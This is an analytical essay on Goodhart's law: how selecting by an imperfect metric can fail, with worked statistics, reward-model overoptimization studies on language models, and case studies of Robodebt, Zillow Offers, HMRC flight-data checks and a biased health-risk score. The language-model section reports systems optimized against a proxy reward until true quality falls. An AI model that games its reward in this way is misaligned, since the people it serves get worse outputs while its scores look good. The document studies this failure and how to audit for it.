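According to the paper, positive covariance lowers the average goal and negative covariance raises it. This is true at a fixed cut-off, but the effect usually reverses when a system keeps a fixed share of the options. For example, if the goal has variance 1 and the gap has variance 0.25, a system without covariance gets 89% of the improvement that a perfect metric would give. With a covariance of 0.25 it gets 94%, and with −0.25 it gets 87%. Positive covariance exaggerates the scores of good options,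 which makes them easier to tell from the rest.

### A heavy tail made by dependence

The paper's other case does end badly. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and cannot fall below 0. The gap tends to be larger for worse options. For an option with goal g, the chance that the gap exceeds x is

exp(−g((x/η)^a − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible gap. Averaged over all options, this chance is (η/x)^a, a power law with tail exponent a. Yet with a = 3, the gap at any single positive goal value has a lighter tail than the normal distribution. The power law appears only when options of all qualities are pooled, and its extreme values come almost entirely from options with goals close to zero.

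The average goal above a high cut-off m is about (η/m)^a, which tends to zero, the worst possible value, as m grows. At a cut-off of 100η, the average is about one millionth when a = 3 and one ten-billionth when a = 5. The paper concludes that the goal decreases faster when the gap has a lighter tail (a larger a), the opposite of what the independent model suggests.

But (η/m)^a is also the chance that the gap exceeds m, and when selection is very hard, this chance nearly equals the selected fraction α. The average goal of the selected options is therefore close to α, whatever the tail exponent. For example, two systems with different tail exponents that each keep one option in a million both have an average goal of about one millionth, provided that selection is hard enough for large gaps to dominate.

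A lighter tail delays that point. If the gap has half the goal's standard deviation, the average goal value of the kept options falls below that of a random draw when the system keeps about one option in 9,000 for a = 3, and about one in 100 million for a = 10. A lighter tail is still safer for a system that keeps a fixed share of options.

### Dependence or tail weight?

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which light tails don't prevent the damage. The goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gap is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 for options with goal values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all other options. The metric is unbiased at every goal value but inaccurate for the mediocre options.

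The average goal is 0.74 in the top 37%, falls to 0.32 in the top 2%, and rises to 0.41 in the top 0.13%. A perfect metric would give an average of about 2.4 in the top 2%. As the cut-off rises, the average tends to 1, not to 0 as the paper states, because among the options that are mismeasured, those with goals closest to 1 need the smallest gaps to pass the cut-off. The example still shows that a normal gap can limit the average goal when the gap depends on the goal, since the average would rise without limit if the gap were independent.

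This supports the objection to the whole approach that most metrics may fail because they reward something bad, and rarely because of large random errors. A system that rates customer service by the number of closed complaints may give its best scores to staff who close complaints without reading them. The gap is large for these staff because their work is poor. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi trace such gaps to causal structure. They distinguish a hidden common cause from two other arrangements, and argue that a system that learns without accounting for that structure can end up misaligned with the goal.

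The objection is correct that independence is a poor default assumption. The tail still matters, because dependence does no harm in the jointly normal case as long as the overall correlation is positive. The outcome depends on how likely large positive gaps are among bad options compared with good ones. Neither a single tail exponent for all options nor a single covariance captures this. The power law in the previous example shows that a heavy tail in pooled data can itself be a sign of dependence.

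In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harm is the plausible default under strong optimization, since a real gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. However, the harmful examples also need specific conditions.

 

Failing to prove that selection is safe is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that selection does harm, and the paper does not estimate how often metrics fail this way.

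### Overoptimization in language models

The best-known measurements of a goal that rises and then falls come from language models. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer, then optimize the language model for a high reward score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how this affects people's actual preference for the language model's answers. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its "gold" score was the goal. The metric was the score of a smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's choices.

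As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the base distribution. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

d(A − Bd),

where A and B depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and is back at its starting level at d = A/B. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, Bd became B ln d. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores.

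Gao and colleagues noted that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall. The remaining explanations are that the gap is heavy-tailed or that it depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence on the goal, because the publicly available reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but they allow that the OpenAI models in the original experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors. A gold score below that of the unselected answers would rule out an independent gap as the cause.

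*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's verdicts served as the goal, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of additional preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, raising this maximum by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to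 a million. The square-root form fitted well throughout, although the data for the smallest proxy were also consistent with a plain logarithm. The theory assumes normally distributed goals, so it is of little use for understanding rare disasters.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with limited capability can still improve on the status quo by maximizing a suitable proxy.

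### A recommender that changes its user

So far, each option had a fixed goal value that the metric either captured or missed. A deployed policy can also change the people it serves, and if a test gets this change wrong, its estimate of the policy's value will be wrong too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a simple simulation in which a recommender shows a user 100 items, each represented by a number. The user has an intrinsic preference of 0.2, but their current preference drifts towards the items they have been shown. The current preference is a weighted average in which each item shown has a weight of 1 and the intrinsic preference has a weight of 5. The metric is correct except that it gives the intrinsic preference a weight of 50, so it underestimates how easily the user's taste shifts.

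After each item the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves by a step that shrinks over time. The policies differ only in the size of this step. Each round earns

1/(0.00001 + distance²)

points, where the distance is between the item and the user's current preference. Among 100,000 policies, metric and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The policy with the highest metric scored 61,099 on the metric and 986 on the goal. The best true score they found was 56,539, so selection by the metric delivered less than 2% of what was available.

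El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the example is not compelling evidence about real systems. Its scoring is another reason not to rely on its numbers. An item that misses the preference by 0.1 earns about 100 points, one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,000, and an exact hit earns 100,000, so a few lucky rounds decide the total. This scoring alone could produce a heavy-tailed gap from any error in the user model, with or without feedback.

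The published figures also conflict with the published formulas. Under the formulas, a policy that showed the number 0 in every round would earn a true score of about 367,000, because the user's preference would drift towards 0. About 1% of the simulated policies have steps small enough to behave almost like this, so the best true score should be far above the published 56,539. The constant policy would score only about 10,900 on the metric, so selecting by the metric would pass it over and still fail. But the constant policy earns its high true score by changing what the user wants, which raises doubts about the goal as well.

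### Why tests on fixed data miss the feedback

Developers usually test a policy on historical data, which record how people behaved under earlier policies, but the goal depends on how people will behave under the new one. No historical sample, however large, can show a change that only the new policy would cause. Developers can observe that change only by deploying the policy, which is one reason to release it in stages.

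Research on performative prediction studies models that change the data they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes two properties of such models. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that follow its deployment leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that follow its own deployment.

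Suppose a news feed shows angry posts in proportion to the share of clicks it expects them to get. Without the feed's influence, 10% of clicks would go to angry posts, and every percentage point of angry posts shown adds half a point to that share. A model trained on the original data predicts 10%. After deployment, the true share is 15%. If the developers retrain on the new data each time, the share rises to 17.5%, then 18.75%, and approaches 20%. At 20%, the predictions are right and retraining changes nothing, but the feed has caused half of the clicks on angry posts.

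Retraining settles in this example because the response is weaker than the change that causes it. If each point shown added more than one point, the share would keep growing until it reached an outside limit. *Performative Prediction* (2020) established conditions of this kind, and a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), sets out the general result that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, given the curvature and smoothness of its error function. Convergence concerns only prediction error, so the stable feed may still be bad for its readers.

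El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback may also create heavy tails, since power laws often appear in systems with feedback loops. They also consider tests whose scores have a narrow range. The gap is the test score minus the real result, so on such a test an enormous gap can come only from a disastrous real result. The upper tail of the gap is then essentially the lower tail of the goal, and its weight depends mainly on how badly a deployed policy can fail. They call this somewhat speculative because the gap and the goal are probably not independent here, so their main theorems do not apply.

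### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media feeds offer some field evidence on the gap between a metric and a goal. Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies, partly as a stand-in for what users value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with users' own ratings. Each user rated about twenty tweets from their feeds. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then built an alternative timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

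Tweets in the alternative timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement timeline, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile to political opponents. The researchers simulated this timeline from existing tweets, so the comparison doesn't show how authors or readers would behave if the platform adopted it. Selection was also very mild, because the timeline took ten tweets from about twenty, whereas a real feed chooses from a far larger pool.

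*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds based on participants' stated preferences overlapped less with the engagement-maximizing feed than a random feed did. Engagement ranking also put less weight on credibility than stated-preference ranking did, most clearly at the top of the feed. Further down, the feeds necessarily converged because both drew on the same limited pool of posts.

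If engagement heavily overrates some posts, one would expect a difference concentrated at the top, but neither study measured the tail of the gap. Stated preferences are also an imperfect goal, because people may say they want serious news because it sounds better, or may misjudge what they will enjoy. The studies show that the two rankings disagree in a consistent direction, which is hard to reconcile with a gap independent of what users say they want.

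### People who adapt to the metric

People can also change their own scores once they know what the system rewards. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this behaviour, which researchers call strategic classification, as a special case of performative prediction. The harm it does depends on how much money or effort it takes to raise a score.

Suppose that a system accepts everyone who scores above 2.33, which is the top 1% when goal values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If scores are honest, the people it accepts have an average goal value of 2.67. Now suppose that people can inflate their scores, and that doing so is worth the effort for anyone who needs half a point or less to get in. Everyone with a goal value above 1.83 then gets in, so the system accepts 3.4% of people instead of 1%, and their average goal value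 is 2.22. The extra people are nearly as good as the others because only those close to the cut-off find it worthwhile to inflate their scores.

An easy trick that lifts anyone over the cut-off does much more damage. If a random 1% of people use it, they take half the places and the average falls to about 1.3. If all the users are below average, because better candidates need the trick less, the average falls to about 0.9. In that case the largest gaps are among people who should not pass, as with the ten faulty options.

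A metric can remain useful even when people respond to it strategically. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models people who know how a decision-maker will score their reports. If the scoring rule can be steep enough, people go to an extreme, and the decision-maker approves exactly the cases they would have approved with full information. If the rule has to be gentler, people shade their reports, and the decision-maker approves many cases only with some probability. Because the same people produce both outcomes, evidence that a metric withstood gaming under one scoring rule may not apply to another.

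## What automation and scale add

Clerks with paper files can follow a bad metric as faithfully as a computer can, but four things change when one metric drives many decisions and nobody judges the individual case. The organisation can score more options, so it selects more strongly on the metric, and it draws more often from the tail of the gap between metric and goal. Any error in the metric recurs in every case, and the system may act thousands of times before anyone notices the first mistake. Stronger selection and extra draws matter most when the tail is heavy, but a recurring error or a late discovery can do great damage even when the tail is light.

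### More candidates for the same places

Suppose a fraud team has time to review 100 cases. If people score the cases by hand, they may get through 1,000, so the team reviews the top 10%. A model can score a million, and the team then reviews only the top 0.01%.

In the earlier example with evenly spread goal values, this change lowers the average goal value of the selected cases from 0.88 to 0.57 when the gap follows a power law with an exponent of 3, but raises it from 0.89 to 0.96 when the gap is normally distributed.

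Some systems act on every case that scores above a threshold, rather than filling a fixed number of places. Scoring more cases does not change the fraction these systems select, so the danger of scale has another source.

### More draws from the tail

Among n independent gaps, about one will exceed the level that each gap has a 1/n chance of exceeding. The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution with exponent a is therefore typically about n^(1/a) times the smallest possible value. The table gives this multiple for two values of a, along with the largest gap, in standard deviations, when gaps are normally distributed.

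| Number of decisions | Normal gap | Power law, a = 3 | Power law, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 22 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 100 | 10,000 |

Going from 100 decisions to a million doubles the largest gap if gaps are normally distributed, but multiplies it by more than 460 if they are heavy-tailed with a = 1.5. In the heavy-tailed case, the largest gap in a batch of a million is typically around 10,000, but about one such batch in 32 will contain a gap above 100,000.

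As the number of decisions grows, the largest gap tends to make up a smaller share of the total. With a = 1.5, the largest of 100 gaps typically accounts for around a tenth of their total. The average gap is three times the smallest, so a million gaps add up to about three million, and the largest accounts for well under 1% of that. An insurer or a tax authority that can absorb any single loss may therefore find large numbers reassuring. But the other 999,999 decisions don't help a claimant harmed by the gap of 10,000, or a firm that one such loss would bankrupt. If the exponent is below 1, the total is no longer reassuring either, because the average gap keeps growing with the number of decisions.

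### The same error in every case

Independent errors of both signs partly cancel. An error that every case shares does not, however many cases there are. If s is the shared error and ξ now stands for what is left of the gap, the metric is

M = G + s + ξ,

and the average gap over many cases tends to s when ξ averages zero.

Officials who assess debts by hand might make independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of £10. A model that does the same job might be wrong by one fixed amount in every case. Nobody knows this amount in advance, but its standard deviation is only £1, so the model is ten times as accurate on any single case. Over n cases, the standard deviation of the total error is £10 × √n for the officials and £1 × n for the model. The two are equal at 100 cases. At a million cases, the officials' total is typically off by £10,000 and the model's by £1 million.

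An error that is the same for everyone doesn't affect a ranking, but it matters when the organisation compares the score with a fixed threshold or uses it to set an amount, such as a debt or a price. An error shared by only some people, such as students or people with irregular earnings, also moves that group up or down the ranking. Either kind of error can affect a very large number of people when many hospitals buy the same risk score, or when an update to a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o reaches all its users at once.

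### Acting before the results arrive

The number of decisions an undiscovered error can affect is the rate of decisions multiplied by the delay before results arrive. A caseworker who closes 20 files a week and hears of mistakes after four weeks has 80 files to reopen. A system that handles 5,000 files a week with the same delay has 20,000 to reopen.

Growth makes delayed results a bigger problem. If results take four weeks to arrive and the total number of decisions doubles every week, only about 6% of the decisions have results. An error rate calculated over all of them will look far too low.

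### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated a single error several hundred thousand times. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official summary of the public inquiry into the scheme, explains that the Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme took income totals for longer periods, often a whole year, and divided them evenly among the fortnights. If the resulting average implied a smaller benefit than the person had received, the scheme treated the difference as a debt.

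An example with invented rates shows how income averaging can create a false debt. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. They then lose the job, earn nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receive A$500 in each. Their income for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only A$75. Averaging therefore produces an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, a total gap of A$5,525 between the calculated debt and the true debt of zero.

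Averaging gives the right answer when a person's earnings are steady. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have stable earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment, but a scheme built to recover money acts only on errors that indicate a debt.

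*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayments of almost A$752 million. The averages are about A$4,000 in debts per person and nearly A$2,000 in repayments per person pursued.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The preface to its report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". SBS News reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", and that a federal court had found averaging unlawful in 2019.

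The scheme's problems were known for years, but nobody with the power to stop it acted on that information. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected the method. The government nevertheless kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

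In 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It later agreed to pay a further A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts the scheme had claimed.

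The evidence suggests systematic bias. Adverse selection was not a cause, because nobody chose to enter the scheme on the basis that its estimate was wrong in their favour. The published figures also don't suggest a heavy tail in the debts, since an alleged overpayment cannot exceed the benefit a person received. The harm to people was much more uneven than the debts. TRT World reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, a risk that could not have been seen from the debt amounts.

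### Zillow Offers

The American property company Zillow bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and tried to resell them at a profit, relying on forecasts of the resale price. The metric was the forecast, the goal was the price the home eventually fetched, and a positive gap meant that Zillow had paid too much.

In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected another $240–265 million of losses in the fourth, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The segment that included the business lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

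A business like this can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose that every home is worth $400,000 and that the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know what their home is worth and accept only offers that are at least that high. Half of them accept, and the company overpays them by an average of $16,000. If the company cuts every offer by $20,000, only 16% accept, but it still overpays those owners by an average of about $10,500. This is adverse selection, in which sellers tend to accept when the company has overestimated their home's value, and it can happen without heavy-tailed errors.

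Real owners know less than this, and some accept a lower price for a quick sale, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Zillow's statement doesn't measure it. The company blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and a housing economist quoted in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* said that "COVID broke our models". Both explanations suggest that one forecasting error affected most of the homes. A comparison with the homes of owners who declined an offer could separate the two causes, because a forecasting error would have inflated Zillow's estimates of those homes just as much, whereas the sellers' choices would have produced overestimates only among the homes it bought.

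The loss was too large to have come from independent pricing errors that averaged zero. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the write-down comes to about $31,000 per home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Independent errors of $20,000 per home that averaged zero would have totaled only about $2 million across 9,680 homes.

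A few terrible purchases could not have caused the loss either. If 1% of the homes accounted for all of it, each would have lost more than $3 million. If no home lost more than $80,000, a fifth of a $400,000 price, at least 3,800 must have lost money. The public figures therefore support a shared forecasting error, probably with some adverse selection, and make a heavy tail across individual homes unlikely.

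Zillow was also buying much faster than it could learn from its sales. In the third quarter it sold only 3,032 homes, less than a third as many as it bought, and a shortage of renovation and resale capacity pushed some sales into the next quarter. RISMedia (2021) reported that when Zillow stopped buying, it held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract. At $400,000 each, that is more than $7 billion of property, and Zillow did not yet know what prices the homes would resell for.

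ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's explanation that the business could become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would make the company's earnings too volatile. Independent forecasting errors would partly cancel out in a larger portfolio, making it steadier relative to its size, but a shared error grows in proportion to the portfolio.

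### Child benefit and flight records

HMRC suspended some claimants' child benefit in 2025, after a pilot that had worked well. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what changed between the pilot and the suspensions. Most parents lose the benefit when they move abroad, but HMRC had no reliable way of finding those who hadn't reported the move. It asked the Home Office to match benefit records against airline passenger data and identify claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The goal was to find people who no longer qualified, and the metric was this apparent absence.

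For the 2024 pilot, HMRC supplied a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that a person was still working in Britain and removed 12% of the matches as a result. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

HMRC had to use temporary staff for the full rollout. They lacked the experience to do the payroll check, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. The flight data also now covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches had stayed about the same.

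The flight data had known faults. The data included passengers who never boarded, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out and came home by ferry or train also appeared to have stayed abroad, as did Northern Ireland residents who returned through Dublin and across the land border.

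By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claimants, about 14,000 people, as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The lower figure of more than 8,000 in the National Audit Office press release appears to leave out 5,327 claimants whose payments HMRC reinstated automatically after a late payroll check.

On a like-for-like basis, the ineligible share of all matches fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Worse targeting may not explain the whole fall, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants through.

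Weekly figures in the National Audit Office report show that HMRC expanded its enquiries before it had closed most of the earlier ones. By mid-September 2025 it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and closed only about 240. It then opened 21,400 more in six weeks. In the first week of this expansion, calls from claimants fell from 8% to 4% of open enquiries, because the number of enquiries jumped while the number of calls hardly changed. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, yet it opened another 9,800 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October.

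HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week and gave claimants a month to respond before it suspended any payment. At that rate, it opens only about 200 enquiries before the first replies are due.

HMRC stated that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a payment. But without the payroll check, staff had little evidence of where a person lived beyond the flight match until that person replied, so their involvement did not amount to case-by-case judgement.

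As with Robodebt, the evidence shows systematic bias, here concentrated among people whose journeys were poorly recorded. Adverse selection played no part. The direct loss was also limited, since a family with two children receives about £45 a week and HMRC had resolved 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December. Some families suffered much more than others from the sudden loss of income, but HMRC collected too little information on claimants' experience to show how much the harm varied.

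### Whole policies as draws from a tail

None of the three cases shows a heavy-tailed gap among individual decisions, so none is a clear example of the failure in the strict sense. That conclusion may change if the options are whole policies, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow for by including strategic plans among the proposals a decision-maker might rank by a metric. Robodebt would then be a single option with an enormous gap.

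Scale can create a heavy tail in the total losses from automated schemes even if the errors in individual cases are modest. When a scheme makes the same error in every case, its total loss is the error per case multiplied by the number of cases. Suppose 1,000 schemes each make an error of £100 per person. If 999 of them cover 1,000 people each and one covers a million, the total loss is £100,000 for each small scheme and £100 million for the large one. More generally, if the sizes of schemes follow a power law, and the error per person is independent of size and has a lighter tail, the total losses follow a power law with the same exponent as the sizes.

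Whether real policies behave like this is an open question. Robodebt, Zillow Offers and the child benefit checks are well documented because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such schemes fail. Estimating the tail would require data on losses from every comparable scheme, including those that worked.

### What automation improves

Human decisions also have gaps, often erratic ones. Two officials may judge the same claim differently, and a slip that adds a zero turns a debt of £300 into one of £3,000. A fixed rule treats identical claims identically and never makes that slip. In the example with the £10 and £1 errors, automation makes the total less reliable but cuts the typical error in each case by nine-tenths, so most claimants would be better off with the model.

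Many officials can also make the same error without an algorithm. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, flawed departmental guidance contributed to 26,000 carers being wrongly recorded as overpaid. The department must review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected, which it expects to take about two years.

A uniform rule is often easier to reverse than thousands of decisions made by individual officials, because nobody has to work out how each official reached a decision. HMRC reinstated its 5,327 payments by mid-November, within weeks of recognising the problem. The Australian government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records. Neither government could return the time that people had spent without the money.

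Auditors can also rerun an automated rule on old cases and compare its results with the correct answers. This works best for common errors. If a rule is wrong in one case in five, a random sample of 30 cases will almost certainly include a mistake. If it makes an enormous mistake in one case in 10,000, a sample of that size has only a 0.3% chance of including one. Automation makes a shared bias much easier to find, but helps much less with finding a heavy tail.

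Outsiders can check a system only if they know it exists and can see its results. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reported just 125 entries on the British government's public register of algorithmic tools, up from 33 a year earlier, and only 11 mentioned fraud.

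## Stating the goal and sampling the gap

Before collecting any data, the assessor of an automated system should write down the goal, the metric, the set of options the system ranks, and the people who bear the loss when the gap is large. The goal should be specific enough that an auditor could score each case against it.

The goal is usually the hardest part to write down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that it may take too long to compute, or that nobody may know how to describe it. In their example, institutions that want to find good scientists look for impact instead, then count citations because impact is also hard to measure. Each substitution adds its own gap. An audit needs a version of the goal that is closer than the metric to what the decision-maker wants, yet specific enough that two auditors with the same file would usually agree. For example, they could check whether someone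 "was not entitled to the payment on the day of the claim" rather than whether the person "deserves investigation", which is too vague.

The set of options matters because the gap can behave differently in a different set. HMRC piloted its child benefit checks on 12 months of flight records and then ran them on five years of records, so the pilot covered a different set of matches from the full run. Naming the people who bear the loss keeps the audit from measuring the wrong thing. An audit of Robodebt that counted only dollars would have missed the worst of the harm.

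### Health costs as a stand-in for health

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The data included the product's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

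The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

| Item | In this case |
|---|---|
| Goal | Health need, scored as the number of active chronic conditions, with blood tests and blood pressure as further checks |
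| Metric | Predicted medical cost |
| Options | The hospital's primary care patients under certain insurance contracts |
| Who bears the loss | Sick patients whose low predicted costs keep them out of the programme |

This goal is itself a stand-in, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. The patients who lose out have scores too low for enrolment, so an audit of enrolled patients alone would miss them.

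The score predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients who cost the same. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to access and mistrust of the health system are among the likely reasons for the lower spending.

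A simulation measured the disparity in programme places by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so a better score would not necessarily raise the share to 46.5%.

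To test what a better score could do, they then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The table shows the share of each outcome found among patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's ranking.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
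| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the outcomes it was not trained on reasonably well. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

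Doctors' review had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A new label could remove most of this gap because it was a systematic difference between two groups. A few enormous errors scattered among 3.7 million patients might have remained after the change without anyone noticing.

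### Drawing the audit sample

Obermeyer and colleagues had health records for every patient, but an assessor who must pay for each measurement, for example by sending someone to interview a claimant, can measure the goal only for an audit sample. That sample needs both options drawn at random from the whole pool and extra options from among the top scores. The random options show the base distribution and can reveal good options that the metric underrates. The top-scoring options show how well the options selected by the metric meet the goal. The auditors should not see the metric, because a high score could sway them. DWP's reviewers likewise do not see the advances model's score.

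In the population of 10,000 options, ten have a goal value of −5 and a score of +5. The assessor can audit only 500 options, and chooses the 100 with the highest scores and 400 at random from the other 9,900. All ten faulty options are in the top 100, so the audits find ten faults there and none among the 400. Pooling the results gives a fault rate of 10 in 500, or 2%, which is twenty times the true rate.

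The remedy is to divide each result by the chance that the option had of entering the sample:

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ.

Here N is the number of options in the pool, yᵢ is the auditor's finding for option i and πᵢ is that option's chance of an audit. The finding can be a goal value, a gap, or 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The top 100 were certain to be audited, so each counts once. The others had a chance of 400 in 9,900, so each one audited counts 24.75 times. The estimated fault rate is (10 × 1 + 0 × 24.75)/10,000 = 0.1%, which is correct.

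The formula fails if some options had no chance of an audit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that corrections for selection bias commonly assume everyone had a non-zero chance of being sampled. Large weights also make the estimate unstable. If the auditors had found one fault among the 400, it would have counted as 24.75 faults and raised the estimated rate to 0.35%.

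For a system that keeps 100 options, the assessor can judge the selected group by the unweighted average goal value of the audited top 100. That average doesn't apply to a stricter system. In this population the top 100 average 1.93 but the top ten average −5, so the assessor should check separately the fraction the system will keep and any smaller fraction it might keep later.

### How many audits are enough

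If a fault affects a share p of a large pool, the chance that n random audits all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if a fault affects one option in 1,000, the chance that 500 audits all miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Random audits | Fault in 1 in 100 | Fault in 1 in 1,000 | Fault in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 3,000 | about 0 | 5% | 74% |

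It takes about 3/p random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs at rate p, or about 3,000 audits for the one-in-1,000 fault. Conversely, if 500 random audits find no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or about one in 167, at 95% confidence.

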